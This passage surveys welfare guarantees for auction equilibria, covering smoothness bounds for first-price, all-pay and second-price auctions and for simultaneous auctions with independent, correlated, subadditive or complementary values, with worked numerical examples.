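A bidder who doesn't know p could choose a fixed bid b. If p is 0, she wins, and her payoff plus p is v − b. If p is just above b, she loses and earns nothing, so the sum is only slightly more than b. The sum she can guarantee is therefore the smaller of v − b and b. This is largest when b is v/2, which guarantees v/2.

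In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium a bidder also doesn't know whether her value is the highest, but she doesn't need to. Anyone can consider bidding half her own value, which earns at least v/2 − p and never less than zero. For each combination of values and bids, the analyst counts v/2 − p for the bidder who has the highest value and zero for everyone else. So the deviations together earn at least half the highest value minus the highest bid. Taking averages, applying one equilibrium inequality per bidder and adding the revenue gives

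expected welfare ≥ ½ · expected highest value.

A random bid does better. Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, let the bidder draw her bid b from the range between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v with density 1/(v − b). The density is a proper one, because its integral over that range is ln(v/(v/e)) = 1. A winning bid of b earns v − b, which exactly cancels the density. Against a rival bid p within the range, her expected payoff is therefore

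Suppose a bidder with value v in a first-price auction deviates to a random bid b, drawn with density 1/(v − b) on [0, (1 − 1/e)v]. If the highest competing bid p is at most (1 − 1/e)v, the bidder's expected utility from the deviation is ∫ (v − b) · 1/(v − b) db, from b = p to b = (1 − 1/e)v, which equals (1 − 1/e)v − p.

If p is above the range, she earns zero, which is still more than this expression. Every Bayes-Nash equilibrium therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimal welfare.

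For a bidder with a value of 100, the random bid averages 36.8 and never exceeds 63.2. The table gives her payoff plus p for several values of p.

| Highest rival bid p | Bid of 50 | Random bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 63.2 |
| 20 | 70 | 63.2 |
| 49 | 99 | 63.2 |
| 51 | 51 | 63.2 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 |

The fixed bid does very well against some prices and badly against others. Randomizing the bid improves the bad cases but makes the good ones worse.

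No other randomization of the deviating bid can guarantee more than 63.2. Suppose the rival's bid is at most p with probability (v/e)/(v − p), for p from 0 to (1 − 1/e)v, so that it is zero with probability 1/e. Any deviating bid in that range then earns v/e on average, and the average rival bid is (1 − 2/e)v. With v = 100, these are 36.8 and 26.4, which add up to 63.2. *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* (2013) presents this as a zero-sum game with value (1 − 1/e)v between the deviating bidder and the price.

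### Smooth auctions

Syrgkanis and Tardos turned the recipe into a general definition. An auction is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any values, each bidder i has a deviation b\*ᵢ, possibly random, such that for all bids b

Σᵢ uᵢ(b\*ᵢ, b₋ᵢ) ≥ λ · OPT − μ · R(b),

where OPT is the optimal welfare and R the revenue. The first-price auction is (1/2, 1)-smooth by the half-value bid and (1 − 1/e, 1)-smooth by the random one. At an equilibrium the bidders' own payoffs add up to at least the left-hand side, so adding the revenue gives

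W ≥ λ · OPT + (1 − μ) · R.

If μ is at most 1, the last term is nonnegative, so W is at least λ · OPT. If μ is greater than 1, we need an upper bound on revenue. Bidders can stay out of the auction, so their equilibrium payoffs are never negative and revenue is at most W. Substituting this bound gives W ≥ (λ/μ) · OPT.

The smoothness condition in the earlier sections subtracted the current welfare. Here it subtracts the revenue, which keeps it usable at outcomes where some bidders lose money. The parameters describe how nearly bidders can claim their part of the optimal allocation at current prices. If they always could, the auction would be (1, 1)-smooth and fully efficient. A smooth auction allows this only approximately, and only for the bidders taken together.

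### The loss as a picture

Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, draws the bidder's problem as a rectangle with bids from 0 to v on the horizontal axis and probabilities from 0 to 1 on the vertical axis, so its area is v. A rising curve x(b) inside the rectangle gives the probability that a bid of b wins.

The payoff from a bid b is (v − b) · x(b), the area of a smaller rectangle in the lower right corner with width v − b and height x(b). The critical bid is above b with probability 1 − x(b), so the area above the curve is the expected critical bid (or less, if the critical bid can exceed v). The possible welfare loss is the part of the large rectangle that these two areas do not cover.

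For the half-value bid, the payoff rectangle has width v/2 and height x(v/2). A second rectangle, in the upper left corner, has width v/2 and height 1 − x(v/2). It lies above the curve because the curve is no higher at smaller bids. The heights of the two rectangles add up to 1, so their areas add up to v/2. If v is 100 and a bid of 50 wins 60% of the time, the areas are 30 and 20.

The picture also gives the better bound, if we use every possible bid at once. Let u be the bidder's equilibrium payoff. No bid b earns more than u, so x(b) is at most u/(v − b), and the area above the curve is at least v − u − u · ln(v/u). Adding u gives

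payoff + expected critical bid ≥ v − u · ln(v/u).

The right-hand side is smallest at u = v/e, where it equals (1 − 1/e)v. Other payoffs give better guarantees, such as 65% of v for a bidder who earns half her value and 77% for one who earns a tenth of it.

### Individual and competitive efficiency

Hartline's review separates two sources of loss, following work that he, Darrell Hoy and Samuel Taggart published in 2014. Individual efficiency concerns the bidder's problem of choosing a bid. An outcome is η-individually efficient if each bidder's payoff plus her expected critical bid is at least η times her value. Competitive efficiency concerns the auction's rules, and asks how much of the competition that bidders face reaches the seller. Write OPT(critical bids) for the optimal welfare that the auction could achieve if each bidder's value were her critical bid. An auction is κ-competitively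 efficient if, for all bids,

revenue ≥ κ · OPT(critical bids).

Suppose three bidders in a first-price auction bid 5, 10 and 15. Their critical bids are 15, 15 and 10. With one item to allocate, the optimum for these critical bids is 15, which is also the revenue. The first-price auction always has κ = 1, because no critical bid exceeds the highest bid.

To combine the two, take the bidder who should win. Her payoff plus her critical bid is at least η times her value. The critical bid is at most the revenue divided by κ, so

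total payoffs + revenue/κ ≥ η · OPT.

Since κ is at most 1, welfare is at least κη times the optimum. In pure equilibria η is 1, because a bidder who knows her critical bid either wins at that price or has a value no higher than it. If she is uncertain about her critical bid, η is at least 1 − 1/e. Welfare in a first-price auction can therefore fall below the optimum only when bidders are uncertain how much they need to bid.

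The same η holds for every auction in which winners pay their bids, so for a new format of this kind we only need to calculate κ. We can consider only deterministic bids when doing so, because randomizing the bids never lowers κ. With m items, one bidder may displace many others, and κ can be as low as 1/m.

### When losers pay too

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins but everyone pays her own bid. Economists use it to model contests in which people spend effort whether or not they win a prize. No fixed bid guarantees a positive lower bound on a bidder's payoff plus her rival's bid. If she bids b and narrowly loses, her payoff is −b and her rival's bid is about b, so the sum is about 0.

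Instead, let the bidder with the highest value draw her bid uniformly between 0 and v, while the others deviate to zero. If the highest rival bid p is at most v, she wins with probability (v − p)/v and pays v/2 on average, so she earns

v · (v − p)/v − v/2 = v/2 − p.

If p is above v, she always loses and earns −v/2, which is more than v/2 − p. The revenue is at least p, so the auction is (1/2, 1)-smooth and its equilibria achieve at least half the optimal welfare. Roughgarden and colleagues point out that all-pay auctions have no pure equilibria, so the bound is useful here only because it extends from fixed to random bids.

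The bound of half the optimal welfare is loose in simple cases. Suppose two bidders know that their values are 2 and 1. In equilibrium, the bidder with value 2 bids uniformly between 0 and 1. The bidder with value 1 bids zero half the time and otherwise also bids uniformly between 0 and 1. The bidder with value 1 wins a quarter of the time, so expected welfare is 1.75, or 87.5% of the optimum. No other pair of values gives a lower percentage in equilibria of this form.

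### When the price hides the competition

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is always a best reply, and if everyone does so the outcome is efficient. But other equilibria can be very inefficient. Suppose the values are 1 and 100, the low-value bidder bids 101 and the high-value bidder bids 0. The low-value bidder wins, pays nothing and earns 1. The high-value bidder would have to bid more than 101 to win, and would then pay 101 and lose 1. Neither gains by deviating, and welfare is 1% of the optimum. Replacing 100 with a larger number, and 101 with a bid above that number, makes the fraction as small as we like.

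All the equilibrium inequalities hold here, but the step from critical bids to revenue fails. The high-value bidder's payoff plus her critical bid is 0 + 101, which exceeds her value, so individual efficiency is perfect, whereas revenue is zero, so competitive efficiency is zero. A rival who keeps others out with a high bid has to pay it in a first-price auction, and the payment counts towards welfare, but in a second-price auction he can keep them out for free.

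The usual remedy is to assume that nobody bids above her value. Consider the deviation to bidding one's true value. If the bidder with the highest value wins this way, she pays a rival's bid. If she loses, some rival bid at least v. In both cases she earns at least v minus the highest bid in the equilibrium. This highest bid is the winner's, so by assumption it is at most the winner's value, which is the welfare W. The equilibrium payoffs are therefore at least OPT − W, and since W is at least the sum of the payoffs,

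W ≥ OPT − W,

which guarantees half the optimum. Syrgkanis and Tardos call such auctions weakly smooth. Their condition subtracts μ₁ times the revenue and μ₂ times the most that the winners could have had to pay, given their bids, and the guarantee is λ/(μ₂ + max(μ₁, 1)). The second-price auction has λ = 1, μ₁ = 0 and μ₂ = 1. They need the no-overbidding assumption only on average.

If bidders never bid above their values, the one-half guarantee is very loose for one item sold alone, because the bidder with the highest value always wins in equilibrium. If she were losing, she could bid her value and win at a price below it. The weaker guarantee is still useful because it also holds when bidders take part in several auctions at once, where they cannot rely on truthful bidding.

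### How loose is 63%?

Vickrey's example loses 2% of the optimum, while the theorem allows a loss of up to 37%. In 2014 Hartline, Hoy and Taggart found an example with independent values that achieves 86.9% of the optimum. For several years nobody knew where the worst case lay between 63% and 87%.

The calculation behind the 63% counts a wrong winner's contribution to welfare only by what she pays. Her value may be much higher. Hoy, Taggart and Wang (2018), in *An Improved Welfare Guarantee for First Price Auctions*, bounded that value directly, using the assumption that values are independent. Suppose bidder i has the highest value but loses to bidder j, who bids more. In equilibrium, i does not gain by raising her bid to bⱼ, and j does not gain by lowering hers to bᵢ. With independent values, the probability of winning is a product with one factor for each rival. When we multiply the two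 inequalities, the factors for all the other bidders cancel, because i and j face the same ones. What remains implies

(vⱼ − bⱼ)/(vⱼ − bᵢ) ≥ q · (vᵢ − bⱼ)/(vᵢ − bᵢ),

where q is the probability that i's value is no higher than it is now.

For example, a bidder with a value of 100 bids 40 and loses to a bid of 50. Based on the payment alone, the winner's value is at least 50. If half of the loser's possible values are higher than 100 (q = 0.5), the inequality raises this lower bound to 57. If only a tenth are higher (q = 0.9), it raises the bound to 80. Averaging numerically over all values gives a guarantee of 74.3% of the optimal welfare.

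Jin and Lu (2022), in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient*, found the exact answer, about 86.5%. They did not look for a better deviation. Instead they described each equilibrium by its distributions of bids. A bidder with value v maximizes v − b times the probability that all her rivals bid less than b. Setting the derivative to zero gives the value that lies behind each bid:

v = b + 1/(Σₖ Bₖ′(b)/Bₖ(b)),

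where the sum runs over her rivals and Bₖ(b) is the probability that rival k bids at most b. With one rival who bids uniformly between 0 and ½, this gives v = 2b, the familiar rule of bidding half one's value. The formula requires independent bids, and it uses the bidder's best reply among all bids instead of a comparison with one chosen alternative.

The search then covers bid distributions for which higher bids always go with higher values. Jin and Lu showed step by step how to change any such set of distributions into a simpler one that is at least as inefficient. The process ends with one bidder whose value is always 1, facing a great many rivals who each have a negligible chance of winning. They then used the calculus of variations to find the least efficient distributions of this form.

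In that worst case, the large bidder bids between 0 and 0.46 and loses about a third of the time, to rivals whose values average 0.59. The lost welfare is 1/e², or 0.135. Her payoff is 0.54 and her average critical bid is 0.13, so the deviation argument can account for only 0.67 of the welfare. The rest is 0.11 in revenue that the seller gets because the large bidder often bids more than she needs to, and 0.09 in payoffs to the small rivals.

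### Correlated values

Vasilis Syrgkanis showed in 2014 that 1 − 1/e is the exact worst case if values may be correlated. In a three-bidder example that attains it, one bidder always has value 1 and the other two share a random value w. This value has the worst-case distribution from above, so it is at most x with probability (1/e)/(1 − x) for x up to 1 − 1/e.

Each of the two knows that the other's value is also w, so they both bid w, as in Bertrand competition. The large bidder then has an expected payoff of 1/e from any bid up to 1 − 1/e, so bidding 0 is a best reply. If she bids 0, she wins only when w is 0, in which case the auctioneer breaks the tie in her favour. Expected welfare is 1/e from the cases in which she wins plus the average of w, which is 1 − 2/e, for a total of 1 − 1/e.

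The proof of the 63% bound is tight here because the wrong winners pay their full values, so counting only their payments does not understate the value they receive. With independent values this could not happen, because a small bidder would not know how high her competitor's value was and would bid below her own value.

The large bidder could also bid 1 − 1/e every time, still earn 1/e, and always win, so this example has an efficient equilibrium too. But Jin and Lu (2022) proved in *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* that small changes to the worst cases can remove the better equilibria and leave only the inefficient one. Even the best equilibrium may therefore achieve no more than 86.5% of the optimum with independent values, or 63% with correlated ones.

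### Linked bids

The random deviation does not depend on anyone's bid, so the 63% guarantee also covers coarse correlated equilibria. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, asked how inefficient these equilibria can be when the bidders know each other's values. They give an example in which Alice's value is 1, Bob's is 2, and a mediator draws one of six pairs of bids.

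| Probability | Alice's bid | Bob's bid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | just above 0 | 0 | Alice |
| 2% | just above 0.1 | 0.1 | Alice |
| 3% | just below 0.5 | 0.5 | Bob |
| 11% | just below 0.8 | 0.8 | Bob |
| 19% | just below 0.9 | 0.9 | Bob |
| 63% | just below 1 | 1 | Bob |

Alice earns 0.038 on average, and her best fixed bid, 0.9, would earn her 0.037. Bob earns 1.016 on average, and would earn 1 if he always bid 1. Neither gains by committing to a fixed bid, yet Alice wins 4% of the time and welfare is 98% of the optimum. This is not a correlated equilibrium, because when the mediator tells Bob to bid 0, he knows that a slightly higher bid would win.

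Feldman and colleagues prove that in every correlated equilibrium the bidder with the highest value wins and pays at least the second-highest value. If the price were sometimes lower, one of the top two bidders would win at most half of the auctions with the lowest prices. She could bid slightly more whenever the mediator recommended one of those low bids, and win the rest at almost no extra cost.

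The worst-case welfare in a coarse correlated equilibrium is 63% of the optimum if bidders may bid above their values and 81.4% if they may not. To prove the second bound, let the highest value be 1 and the second-highest w, and let α and β be the payoffs of these two bidders. Neither bidder can gain by deviating to a fixed bid x, so the probability that the price is at most x cannot exceed α/(1 − x) or β/(w − x). This gives a lower bound on revenue, and adding α and β gives a lower bound on welfare. If nobody overbids, the top bidder can always win by bidding just above w, so α ≥ 1 − w. Minimizing over α, β and w gives 81.4%, at w of about 0.73. Without the inequality α ≥ 1 − w, the minimum is 1 + α · ln α at α = 1/e, which is 63%.

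When Jin and Lu surveyed the results in their paper on the price of stability, the worst case for correlated equilibria with independent private values was known only to lie between 63% and 86.5% of the optimal welfare. A fully efficient correlated equilibrium exists for every distribution of values, so a mediator who chose the equilibrium could avoid the loss.

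## Hidden values and many items for sale

A bidder for a single item can consider bidding half her value without knowing anything about her rivals. When several items are for sale at once, she also has to choose which ones to bid on, and the choice that maximizes total welfare depends on values that only her rivals know.

Sellers often auction each item separately, because bidding on every combination of m items would take 2^m bids from each bidder, more than a million for 20 items. In simultaneous first-price auctions, each bidder submits one bid per item, all at the same time.

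### Bidders who want one item

Suppose each bidder wants only one item, so if she wins several, she gets only the value of the best one. Bikhchandani proved in 1999 that when these bidders know each other's values, every pure equilibrium is efficient. The deviation is for a bidder to bid just above the current price of the item she would get in the efficient allocation, and zero on everything else. The rest of the argument is the same as for a single item.

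Bidders who randomize can do worse. In an example from Roughgarden and colleagues, two bidders compete for two items. Each item is worth 1 to either bidder, and each bidder may bid on only one item. In equilibrium, each picks an item at random and draws a bid between 0 and ½ that is at most x with probability x/(1 − x). A bid of x wins if the rival has picked the other item, or has picked the same item and bid less. The probability of winning is therefore

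½ + ½ · x/(1 − x) = ½ · 1/(1 − x).

The expected payoff from bidding x is 1 − x times the probability of winning, and this product equals ½ for every bid from 0 to ½. A bid above ½ always wins but costs more, so its payoff is lower. Each item gets no bid with probability ¼, so expected welfare is 1.5, or three quarters of the optimum.

With n bidders and n items, the corresponding equilibrium achieves 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n of the optimum. This fraction is 70% for three bidders and 65% for ten, and it approaches 1 − 1/e, or 63%, as n grows. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Weber found this limit in 1979, twenty years before the price of anarchy was defined.

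The example depends on the rule that each bidder may bid on only one item. Without it, a bidder could bid a cent on both items and be almost certain of getting the one her rival had not picked. *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* removes the rule by using more items. With two bidders, there are four items arranged in two rows and two columns. Alice wants one item from each row, Bob wants one from each column, and each item they can use is worth 1. Alice picks a column at random and bids the same amount on both its items, while Bob does the same with a row. They draw their bids from the same distribution as before.

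Now Alice can't protect herself by bidding on both items in the same row. Bob bids the same on both, so if her higher bid loses, her lower one does too. The two bidders always compete for one item, take two others without competition, and leave the fourth without a bid. Welfare is 3 out of a possible 4. With n bidders and n^n items, the ratio of equilibrium welfare to the maximum again approaches 1 − 1/e as n grows.

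If each bidder wants one item and the values are known, every equilibrium of simultaneous first-price auctions achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the optimal welfare. The proof uses the same deviations as for a single-item auction. Each bidder considers making the deviating bid on the item she would get in the optimum and bidding zero on the others. Considering a bid of half her value proves that equilibrium welfare is at least half the optimum, and the random bid raises this bound to 1 − 1/e.

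Much of the loss in these examples comes from not knowing where rivals will bid. *Analyzing the Economic Impact of Decentralization on Users* (2025) considers the opposite extreme, in which each auction sells many identical units and every buyer is negligible. It proves that all winners pay the same price in every equilibrium, because a winner who paid more than another could move to that winner's auction and match their bid.

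### Imaginary rivals

If values are private, a bidder doesn't know which item she would get in the optimum. Suppose Ann values item A at 10 and item B at 8. Ben values one of the two at 9 and the other at 1, and each is equally likely to be his favourite. If he prefers A, the optimum gives A to him and B to Ann, for a total value of 17. If he prefers B, Ann gets A and the total is 19. Ann would like to deviate by bidding half her value on the item she gets in the optimum, but she doesn't know which one that is.

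Ann can get around this by drawing imaginary values for Ben from the known distribution, here by tossing a coin, and bidding as if they were real. Half the time she bids 5 on A, and half the time she bids 4 on B. She will often bid on the item that the real Ben wants, but the guarantee is as good as if she had known his values.

To see why, let w combine one bidder's real values with her rivals' imaginary values. For each w, her deviation earns at least half her value for the item she gets in the optimal allocation for w, minus that item's real price. The analyst averages both terms over all possible values and sums them over the bidders.

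The value terms add up to half the expected optimal welfare because an imaginary list has the same distribution as the real one.

The price terms need the assumption that values are independent. Ann's own values then tell her nothing about her rivals' bids, so the expected price she faces for an item is the same whatever w is. The bidders invent their rivals separately, but the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on whether the draws are linked, so the analyst can use the same w for everybody. In the optimum for w, each item goes to at most one bidder, which means that the sum includes each item's expected price at most once. The total is no more than the expected revenue. Therefore

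expected payoffs ≥ ½ · expected optimum − expected revenue,

and every Bayes-Nash equilibrium achieves at least half the expected optimal welfare, or 1 − 1/e with the random bid.

Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira introduced the idea in 2008 for simultaneous second-price auctions. In 2012 Roughgarden and Syrgkanis independently showed how general it is. By the resulting extension theorem for auctions, if an auction is (λ, μ)-smooth with μ at least 1, every Bayes-Nash equilibrium with independent values achieves at least λ/μ of the expected optimum. The analyst only has to check the smoothness inequality for known values and fixed bids.

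Smooth games need one more step, because their condition subtracts welfare instead of revenue. Revenue depends only on the bids, but welfare also depends on the players' types. After the sampling, the sum contains the welfare of actions that players chose for their real types t, evaluated as if their types were w. *Bayesian Games and the Smoothness Framework* (Syrgkanis, 2012) bounds this quantity with a second deviation, in which a player of type wᵢ acts as if her type were tᵢ. This deviation can't raise her expected utility in equilibrium, so the mismatched welfare is on average no higher than the equilibrium welfare. The guarantee is then λ/(1 + μ), the same as for known types.

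The theorem assumes that a player's type affects others only through her actions and that every type can choose the same actions. The second assumption fails if types are the sizes of drivers' vehicles, because a large truck can't put only a small load on a road. For such games Syrgkanis uses a slightly stronger smoothness condition, which congestion games with players of different sizes satisfy. The bound of 2.618 for affine costs therefore also holds when drivers don't know each other's sizes.

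### When values are correlated

If values are correlated, the guarantee can disappear, even when each bidder wants only one item. Bhawalkar and Roughgarden (2011) gave an example for second-price auctions in which the fraction of the optimum achieved falls in proportion to 1/n^(1/4) as the number of bidders n grows. Feldman, Fu and colleagues (2012) adapted this example to first-price auctions in *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient*.

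One instance of the adapted example has a million groups of three bidders. Each group has one main bidder, who wants any one of 1,001 items, each worth 1 to her. One of these is her reserve item, which no other main bidder wants, but she can't tell which it is. With probability 0.9, the other 1,000 items are a common pool that all the main bidders want, and the other two members of her group each value her reserve item at 0.1. With probability 0.1, nobody else wants any of the other 1,000 items, and the other two members of her group want nothing.

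In the common-pool case, the optimum gives nearly every main bidder her reserve item. Her two rivals both bid 0.1 on it, as in Bertrand competition, so she has to bid at least that much to win it. Suppose she bids 0.1 or more on k items, hoping that one of them is the reserve item. In the other case, which happens one time in ten, she wins all k and pays at least 0.1k, so her expected payment is at least 0.01k. She can't gain more than 1, so k is at most 100, and her chance of winning the reserve item in the common-pool case is at most 10%. Summing everyone's value shows that welfare is at most about 28% of the optimum. In general, this fraction falls as 1/n^(1/6).

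The sampled deviation fails in this example because the bidders' guesses overlap. A main bidder who imagines the rest of the market will nearly always guess that her reserve item is one that really belongs to the common pool. Since a million bidders do this, the sum of the prices they face includes each pool item's price about a thousand times, but the revenue includes it only once. This can't happen with independent values, because an item's expected price doesn't depend on who wants it.

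### Several items for each bidder

Many bidders want more than one item, and the value of each item may depend on which others they win. Suppose Ann values item A alone at 10, item B alone at 8, and the two together at 14. If the optimum gives her both, it is unclear what bidding half her value on each would mean, because the separate values add up to 18.

Syrgkanis and Tardos answer this by representing her value with two lists that each assign an amount to every item. One list assigns 10 to A and 4 to B, which is what each item adds if she gets A first. The other assigns 6 to A and 8 to B, which is what each adds if she gets B first. Her value for any set of items is the higher of the two lists' totals for that set. Both lists give the correct total of 14 for the two items together, and neither overstates the value of one item alone.

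Now Ann deviates by bidding half the amounts on the first list, 5 on A and 2 on B. If she wins both, she earns 14 − 7 = 7. If she wins only A, she earns 5. If she wins only B, she earns 8 − 2 = 6, although she would earn only 2 if B were worth its listed value. In every case, her payoff is at least 7 minus the sum of the two prices, the same guarantee she would have if her value for each item really were the one on the list.

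The argument works for any valuation that is the maximum of several such lists. Roughgarden and colleagues call these valuations complement-free, but most papers call them fractionally subadditive or XOS. They include every valuation with diminishing returns. In that case, there is one list for each order in which the bidder might get the items.

The composition theorem of Syrgkanis and Tardos applies the same idea to any smooth auctions run at the same time. If each auction is (λ, μ)-smooth and the bidders' valuations across auctions are complement-free, the whole market is (λ, μ)-smooth. The proof replaces each bidder's valuation with the list whose total equals her value for her part of the optimum. She then makes the usual deviation in each auction separately, and adding up the inequalities for the auctions gives the inequality for the market.

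Simultaneous first-price auctions therefore achieve at least 63% of the expected optimum when values are independent and complement-free. The sellers don't need to coordinate or even use the same format. If some use all-pay auctions, which are (½, 1)-smooth, the market still achieves at least half of the expected optimum.

The theorem is weaker for auctions held one after another. If a bidder's value is that of the best item she wins, a sequence of (λ, μ)-smooth auctions is (λ, μ + 1)-smooth. For first-price auctions, this guarantees about 32% of the optimal welfare. The deviation may have to depend on the bidder's own earlier bids, because rivals see what happened in earlier auctions and could react.

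In simultaneous auctions, the loss also depends on how freely bidders can set their bids. *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* proves that every mixed equilibrium is efficient if bidders know each other's values and each bidder's value for a set is the sum of her values for the items. But in some auctions a bidder can choose only one multiplier, which scales all her bids in proportion to her values, so to win one more item she has to raise her bids on all the others too. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026) shows that with this restriction, equilibria can achieve as little as 63% of the optimum.

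The restriction rules out most deviations but not the one used to prove the bound. A bidder can still consider a multiplier of one half, or a random multiplier, and if she then wins items that she would not get in the optimum, they never cost her more than they are worth to her. If bidders also have budgets, *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* finds a worst case of 46% for liquid welfare, which counts each bidder's value only up to her budget.

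### Several second-price auctions at once

Welfare bounds for simultaneous second-price auctions need an assumption against overbidding, as they do for a single second-price auction. In the strong version, a bidder's bids on any set of items add up to no more than her value for the set. Under this assumption, Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira proved that Bayes-Nash equilibria achieve at least half the optimal expected welfare if values are independent and complement-free.

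With several items, the strong assumption can rule out sensible bids. Feldman and colleagues describe a bidder who wants one of two items, with a value of 1 for either. Her rival values one item at 0.9 and the other at 1.1, and bids those values. Each item is equally likely to be the cheaper one. One best reply is to bid 0.95 on both. She then wins only the cheaper item, pays 0.9 and earns 0.1. But her bids add up to 1.9, so the strong assumption forbids them.

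A weaker assumption requires only that a bidder's winning bids add up, on average, to no more than her value for the items she wins. This allows the bids of 0.95, because in equilibrium she wins only one item. But whether a bid counts as overbidding now depends on how the others behave, and the assumption can still rule out a bidder's best reply.

Feldman and colleagues show that equilibrium welfare can be low even if bidders avoid dominated strategies, as they would in a single second-price auction. Suppose there are ten items and ten bidders who want one item each. Bidder 10 values each of the first nine items at 1. Each other bidder values the item with her own number, and also item 10, at slightly less than 1. Bidder 10 bids 1 on each of the first nine items, and the others bid their value on item 10 and zero elsewhere. None of these strategies is dominated, and no one gains by deviating.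 Bidder 10 wins nine items for nothing but can use only one, so total welfare is about 2, compared with an optimum of about 10.

### Copying the rivals' bids

A valuation is subadditive if the value of two sets together is never more than the sum of their separate values. This is the broadest natural way to say that items don't complement each other. It includes all valuations that are complement-free in the earlier sense, and others that no price list can represent.

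Suppose a bidder values any one or two of three items at 1, and all three at 2. A price list that never overstates the value of two items must give each pair a total of at most 1. Adding up the three pairs counts every item twice, so the prices of all three items total at most 1.5, less than her value of 2. In general, the ratio of her value to this total can grow with the logarithm of the number of items. Smoothness arguments based on price lists therefore give a guarantee that shrinks as the number of items grows.

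Feldman and colleagues found a deviation that needs no list. Let p be the highest rival bids on the items a bidder would get in the optimum. The bidder draws her own bids b from the equilibrium distribution of p, independently of p, and submits them.

She wins the items where b is at least p. If the two lists had come out the other way round, she would have won the items where p is at least b. The two sets together contain all the items, so by subadditivity their values add up to at least v, the value of the whole set. But b and p are equally likely to come out either way round, so the expected value of what she wins is the same in both cases, and it is at least v/2. She pays at most the sum of her bids, which on average equals the sum of p. Her expected payoff is therefore at least

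v/2 − expected sum of the rivals' highest bids.

In the three-item example, suppose the rival bids 0.3 on a random item and 0 on the others, and the bidder wins ties. She copies this strategy, choosing her random item independently of the rival. One time in three she picks the same item as the rival and wins all three items, and otherwise she wins two. Her average value is 4/3, which is more than half of 2, and she always pays 0.3.

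Summing over the bidders and adding the revenue shows that equilibrium welfare is at least half the optimum. If values are private and independent, the deviating bidder first samples hypothetical values for its rivals to decide which items to aim for, then bids a random draw of those items' prices.

The deviation depends on the bids in the equilibrium under study, so this is not a smoothness argument. The bidder has to know the joint distribution of rival bids, but not which bids will occur. The proof covers mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria when values are known, because b is drawn from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the mediator's actual draw. It also covers Bayes-Nash equilibria with independent values.

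For the same reason, the bound of one half also applies to bidders with constant values who keep their regret low. In the proof, a bidder deviates by bidding the prices from a randomly chosen past round. Because this bid depends on the record of play, the bidder must have low regret against every fixed combination of bids. In a smooth auction, she only needs low regret against one particular bid, which the analyst can specify in advance.

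*Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* shows that the bound of one half is tight, using only two bidders with known values. One example has 10,000 items. Bob values any incomplete set at 1 and the full set at 2. Alice wants just one item, no matter which, and values it at 0.01. In equilibrium, she picks an item at random and bids at most 0.0001 on it. 99% of the time, Bob bids zero on everything and loses only the item Alice picked.

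Bob could double his value by winning that item too, but he doesn't know which one it is. To be sure of the full set, he would have to bid 0.0001 on all 10,000 items, which costs 1, as much as the full set would add to his value. Welfare is at most 1.02, compared with an optimum of 2.

The same worst case of one half applies if losers pay part or all of their bids, so for subadditive values all-pay auctions have the same guarantee as first-price auctions.

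In second-price auctions, the bidder's copied bids might exceed her values. Feldman and colleagues therefore set her bids to zero on a set of items whose prices add up to at least her value for them, so she loses nothing by not trying to win them. The bidders' total payoff is then at least ½ · OPT minus the sum of the winning bids, where OPT is the optimal welfare. If bidders don't overbid, that sum is on average at most the equilibrium welfare W. The total payoff is also at most W, so W ≥ ½ · OPT − W, which guarantees at least a quarter of the optimal welfare. The worst example in their 2012 paper achieves 48.5%, so the one-quarter guarantee may be far from exact.

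### Items that are worth more together

All these guarantees assume that items do not complement each other. If a bidder needs both a left shoe and a right shoe and bids on each separately, she risks paying for one and losing the other. Hassidim, Kaplan, Mansour and Nisan proved in 2011 that with complementary items, mixed equilibria of simultaneous first-price auctions can achieve as little as a fraction of order 1/√m of the optimum, where m is the number of items.

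Letting bidders bid on whole bundles avoids that risk but creates another problem. Hartline illustrates it with 100 items and single-minded bidders, each of whom wants one known bundle and nothing less. Each of 100 small bidders wants a different item, which is worth 1 to her. Two big bidders each want all 100 items and value the full set at 1. The auctioneer accepts the compatible bids with the highest total, and winners pay their bids.

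Suppose the big bidders each bid 1 and the small ones bid 0. One big bidder wins and earns nothing. A small bidder who deviates alone would have to bid at least 1 to win, so she can't gain either. This is therefore an equilibrium with welfare 1, while the optimum is 100. In general, welfare can fall to 1/m of the optimum. The small bidders would win together if they all raised their bids to just over one cent, but the equilibrium inequalities cover only unilateral deviations, so they don't rule out this outcome.

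In the terms of the previous section, individual efficiency is perfect, because each small bidder's critical bid equals her value. The loss is in competitive efficiency, because the small bidders' critical bids add up to 100 while the revenue is only 1.

A different rule for choosing winners lowers the critical bids. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham proposed ranking bids by the amount divided by the square root of the bundle's size, then going down the list and accepting each bid whose items are all still available. A big bidder's bid of 1 for 100 items then counts as 1/√100 = 0.1, so a small bidder can win on its own by bidding just above 0.1 and earn nearly 0.9. The earlier outcome is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

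The new rule can still lose welfare. If each item is worth only 0.1 to the small bidder who wants it, she has no profitable deviation, and welfare is 1 out of a possible 10. The rule's competitive efficiency is 1/√m, so the loss in a pure equilibrium is never of a larger order than this. For Bayes-Nash equilibria, the guarantee is multiplied by 1 − 1/e to account for uncertainty about the critical bid. This gives about 0.63/√m, or 6.3% of the optimal welfare for 100 items. Dütting and Kesselheim proved in 2015 that no auction in which winners pay their bids can have competitive efficiency of a better order than 1/√m in this setting.

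Roughgarden proved in 2014 that no simple auction can do well when items complement each other. He counted an auction as simple if the number of bids each bidder submits grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of items. His proof applies to all such auctions without examining individual formats.

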